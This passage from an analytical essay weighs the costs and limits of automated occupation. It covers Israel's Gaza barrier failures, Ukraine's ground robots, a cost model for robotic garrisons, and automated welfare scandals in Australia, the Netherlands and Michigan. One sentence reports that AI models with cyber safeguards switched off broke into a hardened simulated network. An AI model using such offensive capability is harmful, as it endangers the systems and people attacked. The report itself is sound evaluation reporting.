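Automation may have made the information harder to interpret. Roni Numa, the retired general investigating how the army handled the invasion plan, said some units had thought speech-to-text software could replace Arabic specialists. He objected that a specialist also understands the culture and can interpret what people mean, according to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026). Lyall and Wilson similarly argue that armies with more machines can end up knowing less about the population.

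### Whether the machines or the commanders failed

The case against the technology is strong. Israel had promised a barrier with robots and autonomous systems, but an officer told N12 that two robots were used only to patrol when journalists visited. The remote guns were easy to disable, and soldiers could not always tell which ones still worked. Ynet's *Battle at Yiftach Outpost* reports that a lookout, Isabella Sanger, heard that all five guns at her post were down. She knew the old system well, tested it anyway and found one working gun, which she used to kill attackers trying to escape.

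Carchidi (2023), in *The October 7 Hamas attack*, blames human strategy instead. He argues that the cameras, sensors and links worked as intended until Hamas found ways around them, and that commanders left too few soldiers and backup systems in place. The army's own findings support him. It acknowledged that it had designed the barrier to control mass protests and small infiltrations. A later inquiry into the Paga outpost found that the troops there had also prepared mainly for disturbances at the fence and had never drilled for a large assault, according to Ben Kimon (2026), in *IDF probe*.

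Carchidi's explanation accounts better for the scale of the disaster, because the lookouts gave a prompt warning and nobody was close enough to act on it. But he sets a low standard for the equipment, since a gun that stops working when an enemy attacks its tower is a poor defence even if it meets its specifications. The Defence Ministry similarly argues that it built the fence to stop infiltration rather than a mass breach with explosives. It adds that the sensors gave early warning and that the barrier disrupted more than 30 tunnels.

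Most of this evidence comes from the army's own inquiries. Turgeman's committee judged some of them unsatisfactory, and none examined decisions by political leaders. Helm (2026) reports in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* that Israel still had no state commission of inquiry three years after the attack. A fuller investigation might put more of the blame on the government's policy towards Hamas or its decisions about where to send troops.

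### Whether more autonomy would have helped

A gun that chose its own targets could have kept firing after losing contact with the control room, but attackers could still have destroyed it.

The software controlling the guns would also have had to tell attackers from everyone else. Farmers worked and crowds protested near the fence. If 500 people a day came within range and the software mistook one in 1,000 for an attacker, it would shoot an innocent person every two days on average, or about 180 a year. The army could have required human approval on ordinary days and let the guns fire freely during a mass attack. But it would have had to plan for such an attack in advance, and the software might have mistaken a large protest for one.

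Identifying the attackers became even harder once they were inside Israel. Hamas fighters were among civilians, so helicopter crews struggled to know when to shoot. At about 10:30 a.m. the air force ordered crews to fire on anything moving along the border, but pilots hesitated for fear of hitting hostages. Autonomous aircraft might have followed the order without hesitating and killed more of the hostages.

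Software might have been more useful the night before, when it could have connected the SIM cards, the lookouts' reports and the invasion plan without being influenced by the officers' belief that Hamas wanted calm. Another alert would still have achieved little if commanders had discounted it too. The software could have deployed troops automatically, but then every false alarm would have cost money and deprived soldiers of sleep, and commanders might eventually have switched it off.

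A robotic reserve would have had one clear advantage, since weekend leave would not have reduced its numbers. To be useful on 7 October, it would have needed its own communications and a base away from the front line.

### What redundancy would cost

Backup equipment helps most when one attack can't disable all of it. Suppose each link between the fence and the control room has a probability *p* of failing on its own, and a probability *c* that a single event, such as the loss of the control room, disables every link. With *n* links, the chance of losing them all is

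*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*pⁿ*

If *p* is 50 per cent and *c* is 20 per cent, the chance of losing contact is 60 per cent with one link, 40 per cent with two and 30 per cent with three. Adding links can never bring the chance below 20 per cent. To get below that, the army would need a second control room that attackers were unlikely to reach.

Such equipment need not be expensive compared with the whole barrier. Doubling the budget for the above-ground fence would have added only 2.4 per cent to N12's estimate of the barrier's total cost. Gaza Division commanders had asked for better guns, but the army refused because of the cost.

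A human reserve costs much more. Keeping 2,000 soldiers ready at all times would take a force of 6,000 if a third were on duty at once. If each soldier cost $50,000 a year, the reserve would cost $300 million a year and exceed the original barrier's $1.1 billion cost in less than four years.

An occupier would have to spread its reserve over a whole territory. If robots or fences could delay attackers for 15 minutes and soldiers travelled at 40 kilometres an hour, each post could protect the area within 10 kilometres, or about 314 square kilometres. A country the size of Belgium would need about 100 posts, and more in practice because their areas would have to overlap. If each post had 300 soldiers, with 100 on duty at a time, the reserve would number 30,000. That is a quarter of the 120,000 soldiers and police in the earlier example of a territory with 6 million people. Machines could still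 save a lot of manpower, but only if 100 soldiers were enough to deal with whatever they found.

### What Israel changed

Israel mobilised about 300,000 reservists within days and invaded Gaza. Under the ceasefire of October 2025, its troops withdrew only to a line that left them holding about half the territory, so they were guarding the border from inside Gaza as well. The reservists were mobilised for a war on several fronts, so their number is a poor guide to how many soldiers a permanent border guard would need.

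The inquiry into Nahal Oz recommended compulsory standards for border outposts, including more armoured buildings and trenches, according to Israel National News. Turgeman's committee wanted the army to prioritise early warning and prepare for a surprise war.

Israel has since begun building another barrier, along about 500 kilometres of its eastern border, at an estimated cost of $1.7 billion. The Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Construction on Eastern Border Security Barrier Begins* describes it as part of a plan that also creates a new territorial army division for the region. Pairing the barrier with a division suggests that the army now expects technology to replace fewer troops than before.

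### Guarding a population without governing it

New Lines Magazine's *How changes in the Israeli military led to the failure of October 7* describes the barrier as part of a "virtual occupation" that controlled Palestinians while reducing their direct contact with soldiers. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that Israel still had some of an occupier's duties in Gaza. But Hamas ran the police, courts and schools and collected taxes. The barrier was mainly a test of the first of an occupier's six tasks, holding ground, and only along the edge of the territory.

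That made a large attack easier to prepare. Hamas could train thousands of fighters, and it built a model of the Nahal Oz base for practice. An occupier with patrols, local police and informants inside Gaza would have had a better chance of noticing the preparations. But its cameras and robots would have stood in the streets, where saboteurs could have damaged them without organising an invasion.

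The West Bank, where Israeli soldiers are stationed among the population, is closer to an ordinary occupation. The Los Angeles Times' *Israel deploys remote controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022) describes remote-controlled turrets over the Al Arub refugee camp. Residents said the turrets had repeatedly drenched the hillside in gas. In 2024, according to Middle East Eye's *Israel to deploy automated weapons in occupied West Bank, report says*, the army planned to install dozens of the guns it had used around Gaza at West Bank checkpoints and settlement entrances. The guns may work better there than around Gaza, because soldiers are nearby and armed groups would find it harder to assemble a force large enough to overrun a base.

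## Ground robots in Ukraine, 2023–26: what robotic enforcement would cost

Israel's remote guns stood on fixed towers, so the attackers knew where to aim. Ukraine has mounted similar guns on uncrewed ground vehicles, which are small robots on tracks or wheels, and it uses many more of these vehicles to carry supplies and wounded soldiers. Russia has them too, but no army has used as many in a war as Ukraine's. Although Ukraine is defending its own territory, its experience is the best evidence of what it takes to keep thousands of robots working where people are trying to destroy them, which an occupier would need to know before replacing a garrison with robots.

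Ground robots spread because of aerial drones. Near the front, each side can see and hit almost anything that moves within 20 kilometres, according to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026). Lorries can't safely make the last part of a supply run, and soldiers who carry food and ammunition on foot may die on the way. Ukraine's first companies of robot operators appeared in early 2024, but most units began using the machines only in late 2025 or 2026.

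### Supply runs and a few assaults

Ukraine's defence ministry publishes a monthly count of supply and evacuation missions. *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) gives the October figure in the table, and UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* gives the others.

| Month in 2026 | Missions |
|---|---|
| January | 7,511 |
| May | 14,059 |
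| August | 25,136 |
| October | over 30,000 |
| November | 31,769 |

There were 203,019 missions from January to November, with an average of one every 82 seconds in November. Some of the growth may reflect better recording, because units earn points for documented missions and can spend them on more robots. But the number of units using robots also rose from 117 in January to 230 in May (Bidochko 2026, *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*), so most of the increase is probably real.

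Orders have run well ahead of deliveries. The government planned to buy 50,000 robots in 2026, but by mid-May units had received about 1,000 of the 3,000 they had ordered through a state online marketplace, according to Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook*. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine later reported, in *Over 22,000 UGVs contracted since the start of 2026*, contracts for more than 22,000 robots, nearly double the total for 2025, and thousands of deliveries. It said the overwhelming majority of the contracted robots are for logistics.

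Supply and evacuation are the robots' largest use, but estimates of how much fighting they do vary widely. Bidochko writes that in the 3rd Assault Brigade about 95 per cent of tasks are supply or evacuation and only 2 per cent are combat. In The Insider's *Robots in arms*, an officer at army command puts supply and evacuation at 47 per cent and engineering work, such as laying mines, at about 25 per cent, with combat and special tasks making up the rest.

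Robots have occasionally taken or held ground without soldiers beside them. In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that drones and ground robots had captured a position and taken prisoners with no infantry involved. Before that, a tracked robot with a heavy machine gun, the Droid TW 12.7, had guarded a village crossroads for about six weeks, and no Russian troops got through. According to The Insider, its crew brought it back every evening, which would have left the crossroads without a robot at night. Charter97 (2026), relaying an interview with the unit's commander, reports instead that the crew serviced it every two days, for four hours at first and for two once they had bought extra batteries. On that schedule, the robot would have been away 4 to 8 per cent of the time.

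In a much larger attempt in the autumn of 2026, Ukraine reportedly sent 28 armed robots against Russian lines near Lyman, but Russian drones stopped them (Axe 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*). The account originally came from Russian sources (Defense Express, *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*). Ukraine still needs soldiers to clear trenches and buildings, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. An occupier would also need soldiers to search a block of flats.

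### How long a robot lasts

If every mission carries the same risk *p* of losing the robot, the average number of missions it makes, including its last, is

*N* = 1/*p*

In *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots “Persian elephants”* (Mukhina, 2026), a Ukrainian commander says that robots that once lasted 12 to 15 missions now last three or four near the city of Kupiansk. Near Pokrovsk, supply robots averaged two missions. Small Wars Journal puts the price of a robot at $10,000 to $30,000, and the table assumes $15,000.

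| Place or period | Missions per robot | Risk of loss per mission | Robot cost per mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the war | 12–15 | 7–8% | $1,000–1,250 |
| Near Kupiansk, August 2026 | 3–4 | 25–33% | $3,750–5,000 |
| Near Pokrovsk | 2 | 50% | $7,500 |

These are some of the worst places on the front. If Ukraine had used up all 22,000 robots it ordered for 2026, they would have averaged about nine missions each, and it had not yet received them all. Robots left over from 2025 complicate the calculation, but the typical robot clearly lasts longer than one near Pokrovsk.

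Russian losses are harder to establish. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, reports one Ukrainian count of more than 4,000 Russian ground robots hit in 2026, but a General Staff tally of only 3,213 since 2022. Researchers who count only losses with a photograph or video had found 71 Russian and 207 Ukrainian losses by April.

Ukraine accepts losing many robots because the alternative is losing soldiers. It pays about $340,000 to the family of each soldier killed, enough to buy and deploy about 35 robots, by The Insider's estimate. In one rescue, Russian forces destroyed six robots before a seventh brought back a wounded man after 33 days. Even at $30,000 each, the six would have cost little more than half a death payment.

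Russia's payment would buy 15 to 17 of its most common ground robots, yet its commanders have often been more willing to risk soldiers than robots. Alexei Chadayev, a Russian drone developer, blames bureaucracy and commanders' fear of losing expensive equipment. Officers may be reluctant to use a robot that would save the state money because they have to account for its loss.

An occupier would usually save fewer soldiers' lives for each robot it lost than an army at the front does. A supply robot near Pokrovsk replaces a soldier who might well have died on the same trip, but a robot on an ordinary patrol in a quiet town would replace one who would almost certainly have come home.

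### Signals, ground and spare parts

Drones and mines destroy many robots, but others stop because they lose contact with their operators. Early models had a control range of two to five kilometres, while supply routes now run 15 to 20 kilometres or more. The robots travel at 15 kilometres an hour or less, so a mission can need hours of unbroken contact. Crews switch between radio, fibre-optic cable, relay drones and Starlink satellite internet. Russia can jam radio, and since mid-2026 it has also used jammers against Starlink. Fibre-optic cable is immune to jamming, but a blast or rough ground can cut it.

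An occupier that relies on someone else's network risks losing access to it. Russian troops also used Starlink until a block on unregistered terminals in Ukraine took effect in February 2026. Most units went back to radio, and their robots regularly lost the signal in low ground. Some operators had to stay close to their machines, which put them back in danger.

Wheeled and tracked robots move poorly through mud, craters and rubble. A Ukrainian officer told the Lowy Institute that in some conditions robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five. Cold weather makes a warm motor stand out on a thermal camera. Armour protects a robot but adds weight, which drains the battery faster.

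Repairing the robots takes more organisation than buying them. Soldiers told Euromaidan Press that about 200 models are in use and that they have to modify nearly every one before it works for them, often by adding cameras and a Starlink terminal. One manufacturer said units found it harder to get permission to buy a spare battery than to buy a new robot. The company replaced broken wheels at its own expense so that customers would wait a week instead of a month.

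Standard parts would help, but Andrei Kushniarou, a battalion commander, pointed out that a unit relying on one or two manufacturers is in trouble if a missile hits a factory or parts fail to arrive from China. An occupier with safe factories at home could standardise more easily than Ukraine, but it would still have to move parts and mechanics through the occupied territory.

### Operators and autonomy

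Robots have moved Ukrainian soldiers out of danger without greatly reducing the number of people the army needs. RAND makes this point about remote control, and Bidochko reports that each additional drone still generally requires another operator. The head of Ark Robotics, which builds military robots, estimates that no more than 1 per cent of the systems in combat are truly autonomous. Most systems that their makers call autonomous follow a set path or avoid simple obstacles, while people make the important decisions.

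Autonomous driving is improving quickly. In November 2026, *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina 2026) described a robot that drove itself for almost 20 kilometres. Soldiers had scanned the route beforehand, and the crew watched for mines and Russian drones during the drive. The manufacturer Tencore says its AI has driven robots along a 17-hour front-line route, according to *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (Katola 2026).

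A robot that steers itself still needs a crew if people have to watch for mines. One person can supervise several robots only if the software also detects most hazards and refers the rest to that person. An occupied city would suit such software better than a battlefield in one respect, because the occupier could scan every street and update the map each night. But residents could make the map wrong by morning by parking a few cars or digging a trench.

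### From the front line to the street

Soldiers at the front can treat almost anyone approaching from the enemy's side as a target. In a town, nearly everyone a patrol meets is going to work or shopping. A police robot therefore needs to tell people apart and to have ways of dealing with them short of shooting.

Ukraine's robots have taken prisoners, but only soldiers who surrendered rather than be killed. In the village of Ternuvate, a robot opened fire on a building, and the Russians inside came out with their hands up and lay down in front of it. But a man who ignores a robot's order to show his papers can walk away unless the robot can hold him or someone comes to arrest him.

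City trials have mostly avoided that problem. In September 2023 New York's police put a 400-pound robot called K5 in the Times Square subway station from midnight to 6 a.m. It had cameras and a button for calling help, but it could not climb stairs, and an officer accompanied it. The police ended the trial early in 2024 without publishing evidence that it had reduced crime. The city rented K5 for about $9 an hour, which is less than an officer's wage. Running it around the clock at that rate would cost almost $79,000 a year, plus the officer's pay.

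Singapore went further. In 2021 its authorities spent three weeks in a busy town centre testing robots that looked for smoking in banned areas, illegal street trading and badly parked bicycles. The robots displayed warnings and alerted officers, who decided what to do. After trials lasting more than five years, the police put patrol robots into regular service at Changi Airport in 2023 and announced plans for more. These robots can sound a siren, close off an area and connect a passenger to an officer. They work in a very orderly airport, where few people want to damage them.

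Police have also used robots to kill. In 2016 officers in Dallas used a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman who had shot dead five of their colleagues. The robot kept officers out of his line of fire, but it could not have captured him alive if he had refused to surrender.

Humanoid robots might eventually climb stairs, open doors and restrain people. By late 2025 companies were using them commercially, mostly to move parts and boxes. Robots from the American company Figure loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at a BMW factory during a trial lasting about 11 months. The Chinese company UBTech won a contract worth about $37 million to supply humanoids for border crossings in Guangxi, where their planned work included guiding travellers and helping with inspections. A home robot called Neo went on sale for $20,000, with remote human operators to help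 with chores it had not learned. Restraining a person without injuring anyone is much harder than any of these jobs, because the person moves unpredictably and fights back.

Radio control is also less reliable in built-up areas. An American bomb-disposal veteran writing for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, recalls that his team's robot failed most often when buildings or ditches blocked the signal. The team leader then had to disarm the bomb by hand. An occupier could put radio relays on rooftops, but it would have to protect them too.

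### A robotic garrison for 6 million people

The territory of 6 million people in the earlier example needed 120,000 soldiers and police. Suppose each robot can do the job of one of them. It might work longer hours than a soldier but get less done per hour. Suppose also that each soldier, operator or mechanic costs $100,000 a year, including pay, food, housing and equipment.

The yearly cost of a robot is then

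*K* = *P*(1/*L* + *d* + *u*) + *E* + *w*(1/*m* + 1/*k*)

Here *P* is the price of a robot, *L* its service life in years and *d* the number destroyed per job each year. Parts cost a share *u* of the robot's price each year, *E* is energy and *w* is the cost of an employee. Each operator supervises *m* robots, and each mechanic looks after *k*.

A police robot would need better sensors and software than a Ukrainian supply robot, and probably arms, so the example uses a price of $50,000. The other assumptions are guesses for a fairly calm territory and better software than Ukraine has today.

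| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wear | $50,000 per robot, five-year life | $1.2 billion |
| Losses | 20% of robots destroyed each year | $1.2 billion |
| Parts | 10% of the price each year | $0.6 billion |
| Energy | 5,000 kilowatt-hours per robot at 30 cents | $0.2 billion |
| Mechanics | one for every ten robots | $1.2 billion |
| Operators | one for every ten robots | $1.2 billion |
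| Total | | $5.6 billion |

That is $46,500 per job. Soldiers would cost $12 billion, so the robots would save more than half. Only the 12,000 mechanics would have to be in the territory.

Troop rotation widens the cost gap. If the occupier must employ three soldiers for each one in the territory and counts them all as occupation costs, the human garrison costs $36 billion. Rotating the mechanics the same way raises the robots' total to only about $8 billion. Both figures leave out bases, transport and communications, which were a large part of the American bill in Afghanistan.

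The occupier would also have to build about 48,000 robots a year to replace those that wear out or are destroyed, nearly as many as Ukraine planned to buy in 2026.

### Which assumptions decide the answer

Each line of the next table changes one assumption and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| None | $5.6 billion |
| Two robots per job | $11.2 billion |
| Robots cost $150,000 each | $11.6 billion |
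| One operator per robot | $16.4 billion |
| Each job loses a robot every month | $76 billion |
| Soldiers instead of robots | $12 billion |

The cost of a robotic garrison depends heavily on how many robots each operator can handle. With one operator per robot, as in Ukraine today, the garrison costs over a third more than soldiers. It breaks even at about 1.6 robots per operator, which looks achievable if AI does most of the driving on mapped streets. Energy has little effect on the total, since doubling its price adds only $0.2 billion.

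However, an operator who can watch ten robots on a normal night may manage only two during a riot, when all the robots need help at once. To have enough operators for a night of riots in every district, the occupier would need 60,000 of them, which raises the total to $10.4 billion. It could save money by letting the robots act alone during riots, but that is when they would be most likely to hurt the wrong people.

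Losses could matter even more. If robots were lost at the same rate as near Kupiansk, one that went out once a day would last less than four days. Keeping one job filled for a year would take about 100 robots and cost more than $5 million. No occupier could police a territory that way if resisters had as many drones as the Russian army.

In a territory with less fighting, robots cost less than soldiers until resisters destroy about 1.3 per job each year, which is more than 400 a day across the territory. Iraqi insurgents made just over 200 attacks a day at their peak, in a country with nearly five times as many people. To make robots as expensive as soldiers, resisters would therefore need to make about ten times as many attacks per inhabitant as the Iraqi insurgents did, even if every attack destroyed a robot.

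That comparison may favor the robots too much. Attacking an American patrol took weapons and a willingness to die, while a teenager might disable a robot with a hammer. People who would never kill a soldier might be willing to break a machine. The occupier could arm its robots and punish vandals harshly, but it would then use lethal force to protect property, and more of the population might join in.

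Wages can reverse the result. If soldiers, operators and mechanics all cost $50,000 a year, the human garrison costs $6 billion and the robots $4.4 billion. At $25,000, the human garrison is cheaper. Robotic enforcement would therefore save the most money for a rich country, the kind of conqueror Gartzke has in mind.

Local police are cheaper still. In the Malayan mix described earlier, about 77,000 of the 120,000 were local and 43,000 were foreign soldiers. If a local officer costs $15,000, the whole force costs about $5.5 billion, almost the same as the robots. Keeping the local officers and replacing only the foreign soldiers with robots is cheapest, at about $3.2 billion. Replacing the local officers too would add $2.4 billion, so an occupier would do it only if it distrusted them or could not recruit enough.

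Hackers might also disable the fleet or turn it on its owner, and AI is making such attacks easier. In a British government study, two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off broke into a hardened simulated company network in every run they completed (AI Security Institute, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026, as reported in Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

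### If machines built and repaired the machines

Most of a robot's price pays for human labor, including the labor of making its parts. Automated factories could therefore make robots much cheaper, and automated workshops could replace most of the mechanics. If the price fell to $10,000, one mechanic looked after 100 robots and one operator supervised 50, the cost per job would drop from $46,500 to $9,500. The whole garrison would cost about $1.1 billion a year and employ 3,600 people.

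Sabotage would then hurt the occupier much less. Resisters would have to destroy about nine robots per job each year, instead of 1.3, before soldiers became the cheaper choice. They would probably do better to attack charging stations, workshops or the communications network.

An embargo on chips or batteries could still push the price back up. Repair is also harder to automate than assembly, because a factory handles identical parts in a fixed order, while a workshop near the front gets robots with varied damage, such as a bent axle, a burnt cable or mud in the motor. The occupier might avoid some repairs by scrapping damaged robots, as long as new ones kept arriving.

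At $9,500 a job, robots would cost less than a $15,000 local constable, so an occupier would no longer save money by hiring police from the population. It might still want a few constables for what they knew about their neighbours.

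## Automated welfare decisions in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan

Even with robots as guards, an occupier must decide who gets identity papers, who owes tax and who qualifies for a pension. Automated administration leaves these decisions to software, with little or no human review. In the 2010s Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan used software to look for overpaid welfare benefits, and each wrongly penalised tens or hundreds of thousands of people. These governments kept good records and had mostly cooperative citizens, so an occupier would probably find the work harder.

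### Robodebt's averaged incomes

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. It compared the income that welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with data from the tax office, which often covered a whole year. To make the two comparable, the software spread the yearly figure evenly:

*a* = *Y* / 26

Here *Y* is a person's income for the year and *a* is the income the software assumed for each of the 26 fortnights. If *a* was higher than the reported income, the agency asked the person to explain the difference and issued a debt to anyone who did not explain it adequately.

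Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and then loses her job. For the next 13 fortnights she truthfully reports no income and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. The software spreads her A$26,000 in earnings evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100, an income of A$1,000 would have entitled her to only A$50, so she appears to have been overpaid A$450 each fortnight. The bill is 13 × A$450 = A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

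Averaging is accurate only for people with steady incomes, and many people need benefits because their incomes vary. LSJ, a magazine for lawyers, reports the objection that the scheme made recipients prove they owed nothing, when the agency should have had to prove the debt. The woman in the example might need payslips from an employer she had left years before. Some recipients could not answer the letters because of disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, and private debt collectors pursued some of the money.

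Beach (2026), the Federal Court judge who approved the latest settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, spread over about 433,000 people. The government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them by cutting their benefits, keeping their tax refunds and taking money from their bank accounts. These totals don't give an ordinary error rate, because every debt based on averaging alone was unlawful, even though some of those people had in fact been overpaid.

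The government has since repaid money it collected, and paid about A$112 million under a first settlement in 2021. In June 2026, the court approved a second settlement of A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants and a total cost to the government of more than A$2.4 billion. That total is almost exactly the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements, so the unlawful debts probably make up most of it. The government had expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

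### The Dutch risk scores

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefits in advance and later recovers any excess. In 2013 it began scoring applications with a "risk classification model" that adjusted itself as it processed more cases. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that applicants without Dutch citizenship received higher risk scores. The authority suspended payments at once to families the model flagged and passed their files to a civil servant, who could not see the reasons for the score. Parents who asked what was wrong with their papers often got no answer.

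People made the final decision in these cases, but under very rigid rules. If a childcare contract lacked a signature, the authority could demand back every euro it had paid. The benefit covered up to 96 per cent of childcare costs for parents on low incomes and a third for those on high incomes. On a bill of €8,000, a missing signature could cost a poor family €7,680 and a rich one about €2,700. Parents whom officials labelled as fraudsters automatically lost the right to pay in instalments if they owed more than €3,000, so a poor family given that label would have to repay the €7,680 all at once. The authority also had to seize enough from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of the checks, which gave it a motive to find fraud.

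Amnesty gives no error rate for the Dutch model. In a later investigation of a Danish welfare algorithm that looks for claimants who have moved abroad, it found that 90 per cent of the resulting cases were not fraud, according to Fortune (2024). A government can tolerate such a rate if selection only starts an inquiry, but in the Netherlands a selected family lost its payments before anyone had looked at the file.

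By the end of 2025 officials had assessed all 69,000-plus applications for compensation, according to a minister's letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. The government told the senate that it had so far paid an average of €40,400 per recognised parent and over €1.7 billion in total (Eerste Kamer, 2026). These figures imply about 42,000 recognised parents. The government has budgeted more than €11 billion for the whole recovery operation. Another 286 parents claimed for further damage in April and May 2026, according to Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's official publications site.

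### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan began using a new computer system, MiDAS, to decide unemployment fraud cases by itself. MiDAS looked for mismatches between claimants' and employers' records, going back as far as 2007, and sent questionnaires to the people it selected. Many had long since stopped checking their online accounts, and the system could treat a missing answer as fraud. The state then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times their value. Someone accused of wrongly receiving $3,000 could owe $15,000 before interest.

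The state later acknowledged that no human had double-checked the system's conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024). Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024) reports that neither the agency nor the state could offer evidence for the accusations when lawyers asked for it. By then the state had taken wages and tax refunds, and some of the accused had lost their homes.

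Michigan's fraud findings were wrong 93 per cent of the time when no person reviewed them, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports a state audit's finding that only 8 per cent of fraud findings were upheld on appeal. Appeals alone are weak evidence because innocent people are more likely to appeal, but the state's own review produced nearly the same error rate. According to Carr, about 40,000 people were wrongly accused.

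The state refunded what it had taken and agreed to pay another $20 million to about 3,000 people, or roughly $6,700 each before legal fees. A judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024. Michigan Public (2022) reported that the settlement excluded many other victims because it covered only people whose money the state first took after a cut-off date.

### How the errors came to light

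All three governments had warnings long before they finished paying for the damage.

| System | Began | Early warning | Change of course | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | July 2015 | government lawyers, late 2014 | November 2019 | payments due until July 2028 |
| Dutch risk scores | 2013 | advisory councils, 2016–17 | cabinet resigned, January 2021 | claims still arriving in 2026 |
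| MiDAS | October 2013 | claimants' lawsuit, 2015 | 2015 | settlement approved, January 2024 |

In Australia the first objections came from staff. Lawyers in the social services department advised in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law, and a briefing to ministers in February 2015 mentioned the need for legislation. The proposal to cabinet did not mention averaging. Tribunals then rejected averaged debts in many cases, but the government continued the scheme. By early 2017 the scheme's faults were widely known, and a royal commission later found that the responsible minister had abused his power by using recipients' information in the media to discourage criticism.

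A former recipient, Deanna Amato, brought a test case in 2019, and the government admitted that the scheme was unlawful, according to The Conversation. The royal commission, which began in 2022, made thousands of documents public. Many had not come out in the first class action, and they led to the second settlement.

The Dutch scandal took longer to surface because parents could not find out how the authority had selected them. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of 232 families, and lawyers and whistle-blowers also raised the alarm. Reporters at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL made it a national story in 2018. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented, and the cabinet fell the following month. In Michigan, claimants' lawyers and the state auditor exposed the errors, and the state's supreme court ruled in 2022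 that victims could claim damages.

An occupied population may have no vote, no free press and only courts that the occupier appoints. The occupier's own parliament or auditors might still object, as they have to some wartime abuses, but politicians at home would lose few votes by ignoring foreigners' complaints about benefits. Oversight may also be weak from the start. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems in countries ranging from the United States to China and reports that centralised systems run by security and military institutions often escaped formal oversight. Users also ignored rules that required human checks, and governments reused administrative data to punish political opponents. An occupation would usually put security and military institutions in charge of ordinary paperwork.

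### Whether an occupier would mind the errors

A ruthless occupier might see no reason to compensate anyone and could treat wrongful debts as a crude tax. If Australia had faced no courts, it could have kept the A$751 million it collected, about A$2,000 from each person who paid.

That reply is strongest when the occupier needs little from the people it penalises. It may also hold if errors fall mainly on a group that other inhabitants distrust. The Dutch authority's victims were disproportionately immigrants and people on low incomes, which may help explain why most of the public took so long to notice. An occupier could similarly ensure that its errors fall on a minority and keep everyone else's cooperation.

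But most rulers impose penalties to change behaviour as well as to raise money, and wrongful penalties weaken the reason to obey. If a cheat has a probability *q* of receiving a fine *F* and an honest person has a probability *r*, the expected saving from honesty is

*D* = *F*(*q* − *r*)

Suppose a trader owes 200 in tax and the fine for hiding it is 1,000. If cheats have a 50 per cent chance of a fine and honest traders 5 per cent, honesty saves 450 in expected fines, which is more than the 200 in tax. If errors raise the honest trader's risk to 40 per cent, honesty saves only 100, so the trader is better off cheating. Larger fines would restore the incentive but would also ruin more innocent people.

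This is a milder version of the backlash against indiscriminate force, since a person who loses a benefit is less likely to take up arms than one who loses a relative to a bomb. The immediate damage is to revenue. An occupier that collects $1 billion from honest declarations and another $50 million from wrongful fines is still worse off if the fines drive people to hide another tenth of their taxable income.

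Errors also reduce what the occupier knows. *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the royal commission, says that Robodebt made many people less willing to deal with government services and trust them. People who expect any contact to end in a penalty stop updating their addresses and move their business into cash. The registers then become less accurate, which causes more errors. An occupier can make it hard to stay out of the system by tying services to registration, as Russia does with digital identity checks in occupied Ukraine, but people can still give false answers. If an informant's mother wrongly loses her pension, the occupier could lose a source that no register can replace.

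### Whether better AI would prevent them

Robodebt's method was primitive. A current AI system could read payslips, detect a gap between two jobs and write to the employer for the missing dates. It would very likely catch the mistake in the example above, and could do so for hundreds of thousands of people at little cost.

Better software would have helped less with the other causes. The Dutch model learned from data and sent its selections to human reviewers, yet the harshest decisions came from the rules on signatures and repayment. In Australia, the department knew about the legal problem before it sent the first letter. Ministers wanted savings, and a more capable system with the same target might have produced more convincing letters for the same invalid debts. An AI system that refused to send the letters would have helped the recipients more, but officials who had bypassed their own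 lawyers might have replaced it.

Even an accurate system can accuse mostly innocent people if few people cheat. Suppose an occupier checks 4 million adults and its software catches 95 per cent of cheats. The table gives the share of accused people who are innocent.

| Honest people wrongly flagged | If 1% cheat | If 20% cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84% | 17% |
| 1% | 51% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 9% | under 1% |

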